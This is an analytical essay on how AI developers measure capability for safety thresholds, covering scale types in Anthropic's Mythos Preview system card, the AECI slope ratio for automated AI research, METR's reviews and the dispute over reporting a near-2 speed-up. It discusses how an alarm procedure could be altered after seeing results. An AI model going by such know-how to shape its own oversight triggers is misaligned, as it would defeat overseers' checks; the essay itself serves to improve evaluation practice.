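OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels". Both companies define most levels by what a model could help someone do, which requires ranking capabilities but not measuring the distance between them. For AI research, both also use rates of progress. One of Google DeepMind's 2025 levels refers to AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. One of OpenAI's Critical conditions is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

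OpenAI's condition is stated in calendar time, which has equal units. But applying it requires judging whether a future improvement is as large as the one from o1 to o3, which means comparing gaps at different levels of capability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, reports both kinds of result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described the first model to complete expert-level cybersecurity tasks, which is a threshold finding. It also estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, was doubling about every eight months. This doesn't show how fast capability itself is growing.

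Earlier company policies based the timing of repeat tests on growth in effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy of the same year required them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, close to its past rate, tests would be due about every three, seven and nine months, respectively.

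A compute trigger limits how far a developer can go without testing, using a quantity the developer can track during training. It can do this even if equal multiples of compute bring unequal gains in capability. Its weakness is that capability can rise by other means. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction loss, so a trigger that measured algorithmic gains by loss would have missed most of the improvement between them. Anthropic's 2026 policy instead requires a new discussion of risk when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. This covers gains from any source, but the company judges which gains are significant.

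### One system card, several kinds of number

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses almost every kind of scale.

| Result for Mythos Preview | Type of scale | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of its help with weapons, from 0 to 4: median 2 | Ordinal | At least half the experts gave 2 or more |
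| Critical errors in a laboratory plan: average 4.3 of a possible 18 | Count | Fewer errors than with the previous model |
| Biological design task: above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Order | Better than most of that group |
| Speed of a program it rewrote: 399 times the original | Ratio | A claim about running time |
| Staff productivity: about 4 times as high | Reported ratio | What staff said, if they all understood the question alike |

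More than a dozen experts gave the ratings. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help people make known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. Both thresholds depend only on the order of the five ratings, whereas an average would treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 0 to 1. Two biology experts gave Mythos Preview a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

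The laboratory plans came from biologists with PhD-level training, working with or without AI. Graders checked each plan at 18 points where an error would make the procedure fail. People using the newer model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers a result below 1.8 notable. Measured in errors, Mythos Preview covered 48% of the distance from Opus 4.6 to that threshold. But one critical error is enough to make a plan fail, and the last few errors may be the hardest to remove. The best plan made with each model had two errors.

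The program in the speed test is a kernel, a small piece of code that runs on an AI chip. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast, and Mythos Preview's version ran 2.1 times as fast as that. This ratio compares running times but doesn't measure relative skill. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours, and a 300-fold one with 40 hours. By these figures, going from 4-fold to 200-fold, a 50-fold gain, takes seven more hours, while going from 200-fold to 300-fold, a 50% gain, takes another 32. Opus 4.6 also reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard one.

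Anthropic used test tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, since a model that failed them was probably not close to replacing researchers. Recent models pass nearly all of these tasks. Passing doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher, so the results no longer provide evidence either way.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its experience of using the model. It also asked 18 staff members whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. If the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who would say yes could be from under 1% to about 27%. For the previous model, the numbers fell when Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold those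 discussions this time.

In a May review, METR (2026) judged that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

### The slope ratio

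Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. As of April 2026, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic summarised the second condition as compressing two years of progress into one. Because that condition concerns the rate of progress, Anthropic needed a scale to measure it.

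Anthropic adapted the ECI, Epoch AI's single ability score fitted across many benchmarks. Its version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its own models and keeps only the models that set a new high score. It then fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

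Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The choice of breakpoint hardly changes the earlier slope, but it can more than double the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 two months later. That score was also imprecise, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

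Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend at the time. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7, the next release, about one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so set no new high.

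Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress:

- It interviewed the people behind the advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but withheld the details from the public.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, not what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to later ones.
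- Staff reported a productivity gain of about four times (a geometric mean, with widely varying answers), which Anthropic estimated would less than double overall progress.
- Several early reports that the model had made major research contributions shrank on closer inspection.

The second reason means that the slope, which measures past progress, can neither show that a new model is speeding up research nor rule it out.

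### What "four times as productive" implies

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times as large as staff reported. It argued that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that returns diminish as they do more research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much lower figure. If developers don't add computation faster, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally for finding better algorithms, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. The gain in labour must keep growing to sustain the faster pace as ideas become harder to find, and she suggests that about ten times may be needed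 by now.

A fourfold gain is therefore a tenth of what Anthropic thinks is necessary, but at the lower end of Cotra's starting range. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The survey measures only productivity, so it can't show which conversion is right.

Respondents may not mean the same thing by "four times". In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. If a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand, she has worked ten times as fast. But if only two of the charts were worth making, she got only two hours' worth of useful work done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes asking employees who clearly understand such distinctions and have thought about AI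 forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. Their answers would be easier to interpret, though people with a strong interest in forecasting may also have strong expectations about AI.

Counting output doesn't rely on opinions but has a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

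### METR's November assessment

METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That judgment drew on evidence that isn't public. The AECI analysis gives a separate estimate, which changes with several reasonable choices about how to do the analysis.

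| Analysis | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

The first three results come from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and the fourth comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the 95% interval covers only error in the models' scores. The wider range, from almost no speedup to nearly triple Anthropic's earlier pace, comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. More precise scores on the same benchmarks would narrow the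 95% interval but might leave the wider range almost as wide.

The figure of 1.4 instead compares progress across the industry. It is lower than 1.9, as one would expect if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024. The earlier period would then include much of OpenAI's faster progress, making the measured increase smaller. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI.

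Estimates of progress also depend on the shape of the fitted trend. The LessWrong user dprkay had Claude refit METR's graph in several ways (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). A one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line gave a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to allow time for a new model to affect research, gave 1.69. dprkay also points out that designers build benchmarks in response to current models, which might make an index's trend closer to a straight line.

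METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average, but METR gave these answers little weight. Under the conversion implied by Anthropic's April figures, a 12-fold productivity gain would speed up progress about 1.6-fold.

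Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the scale and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### The dispute over "not yet 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research in its contents. According to Cotra, the new version requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI automation be a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, the threshold also covers future progress, which the slope ratio can't measure.

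The public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also described a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

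METR was right about the wording, because Anthropic's sentence matched its own central estimate of 1.97, which is below 2. But that estimate is only 1.5% below 2, while METR's AECI estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Even assuming that the index has equal units, no measurement available in August could have shown whether the true ratio was above or below 2, so nobody had established the margin that "not yet" suggests.

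In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so it disagreed with the company about whether the warning should have been triggered.

The estimates rose over the following months. Mowshowitz reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times included more unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from released models alone for a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed, but adding the unreleased models makes that hard to maintain. Which models are included can therefore matter as much as which tests are used,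 and outsiders can't check the choice of models.

In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### Changing the scale changes the ratio

Suppose an index has values of 100, 110 and 130 at yearly intervals. The gains are 10 and 20 points, so the slope ratio is 2, exactly at Anthropic's threshold. Two other scales put the same three models in the same order:

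| Scale | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index value x | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 2^(x/10) | 1,024 | 6,144 | 6 |
| −2^(−x/10) | 4/8,192 | 3/8,192 | 0.75 |

On the second scale, progress speeds up sixfold, and on the third it slows down. Other increasing transformations can produce any positive ratio between the two years' gains, because they can assign any share of the total gain to the first year.

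Few people would defend the third scale as a measure of capability. The second scale is harder to dismiss because, for any kind of task where a ten-point increase in the index doubles the odds of success, the scale is proportional to those odds.

An abrupt change in the speed of progress depends less on the scale than a gradual one does, but only over short periods, because a yearly gain averages over a range of capability. METR's comparison has the same problem, since it compares a year of recent progress with more than a year and a half of earlier progress at lower levels. Comparing shorter periods on each side of the break would reduce this dependence on the scale, but each period would contain fewer models, so one unusual release could determine the result.

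### Using an index as an alarm

An alarm can work even if the scale it uses has unequal units. A town by a river can agree to evacuate when the water reaches a certain mark, even if the marks are unevenly spaced. It can also agree to inspect the dam if the water passes twice as many marks in one hour as in the hour before, and everyone can check whether that has happened. Likewise, a company can agree that a slope ratio of 2 on a particular index will trigger an investigation, whether or not the index measures capability in equal steps.

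This is a good defence of Anthropic's index if the company fixes the procedure before seeing the result. Otherwise, it could change the procedure to alter the result. Anthropic would have to decide in advance which benchmarks to use, where to put the breakpoint, whether to include unreleased models, and how to add new tests when old ones become too easy. Its breakpoints in April were the three models before the latest release, so they would move with every new model. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure, which makes changes to the tests unavoidable. When the tests change, Anthropic could run the old and new versions together for a while and publish both results.

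In simulations of steady progress, Ho and colleagues' method gave false alarms 38% of the time on average. That rate might be acceptable for an alarm that prompts further investigation, but not for one that stops training automatically.

The other risk is missing an acceleration. A scale that compresses gains among the best models can hide one, as −2^(−x/10) does in the example. AI could also be sustaining a trend that would otherwise have slowed as new ideas became harder to find. Anthropic argues that AI can't be speeding up progress if overall progress hasn't sped up, so checking for a steady slope is a good first step. But a company that sees one still needs to look at how its researchers work, which tasks they hand over to AI, and how much of the result they have to redo. Anthropic and METR both used such evidence, and it deserves more weight than small differences in a slope ratio.

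### What a report should state

A safety report that gives a threshold finding should name the task, the passing standard and the test setup. The setup can matter a lot, as Opus 4.6's kernel results of 190 and 427 show. If the standard is human performance, the report should also describe the people tested. The 57 participants in the biological design task came from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and had two to three hours. A score above their 75th percentile is a much stronger result than a score above the 75th percentile of biology students.

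A claim about margin or rate should also name the scale and explain why its steps are treated as equal. If the company has no such reason, it can still report the number as a result on that scale. The stated uncertainty should cover the choice of benchmarks, models and fitted curve as well as random error in the scores.

Companies omit results under alternative scales more often than any other part of a safety evaluation. An increasing transformation of the scale can produce any ratio, so a company should choose a few scales in advance and have a reason for each, such as odds and log-odds of success, or minutes and doublings of task length. Epoch AI set an example for the related problem of trend shapes by comparing seven, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one bend, and several smooth accelerating curves. Nguyen and Fithian recommend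 publishing time horizons with diagnostic plots that show how task length relates to difficulty for AI.

Reporting METR's result this way would take two sentences: "Anthropic's best models gained points on its internal index of well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 given error in the scores and from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, and it is 1.4 when other developers' models are included." A company that can't publish its benchmark scores for commercial reasons could still publish these ratios, along with the ratio on each alternative scale.
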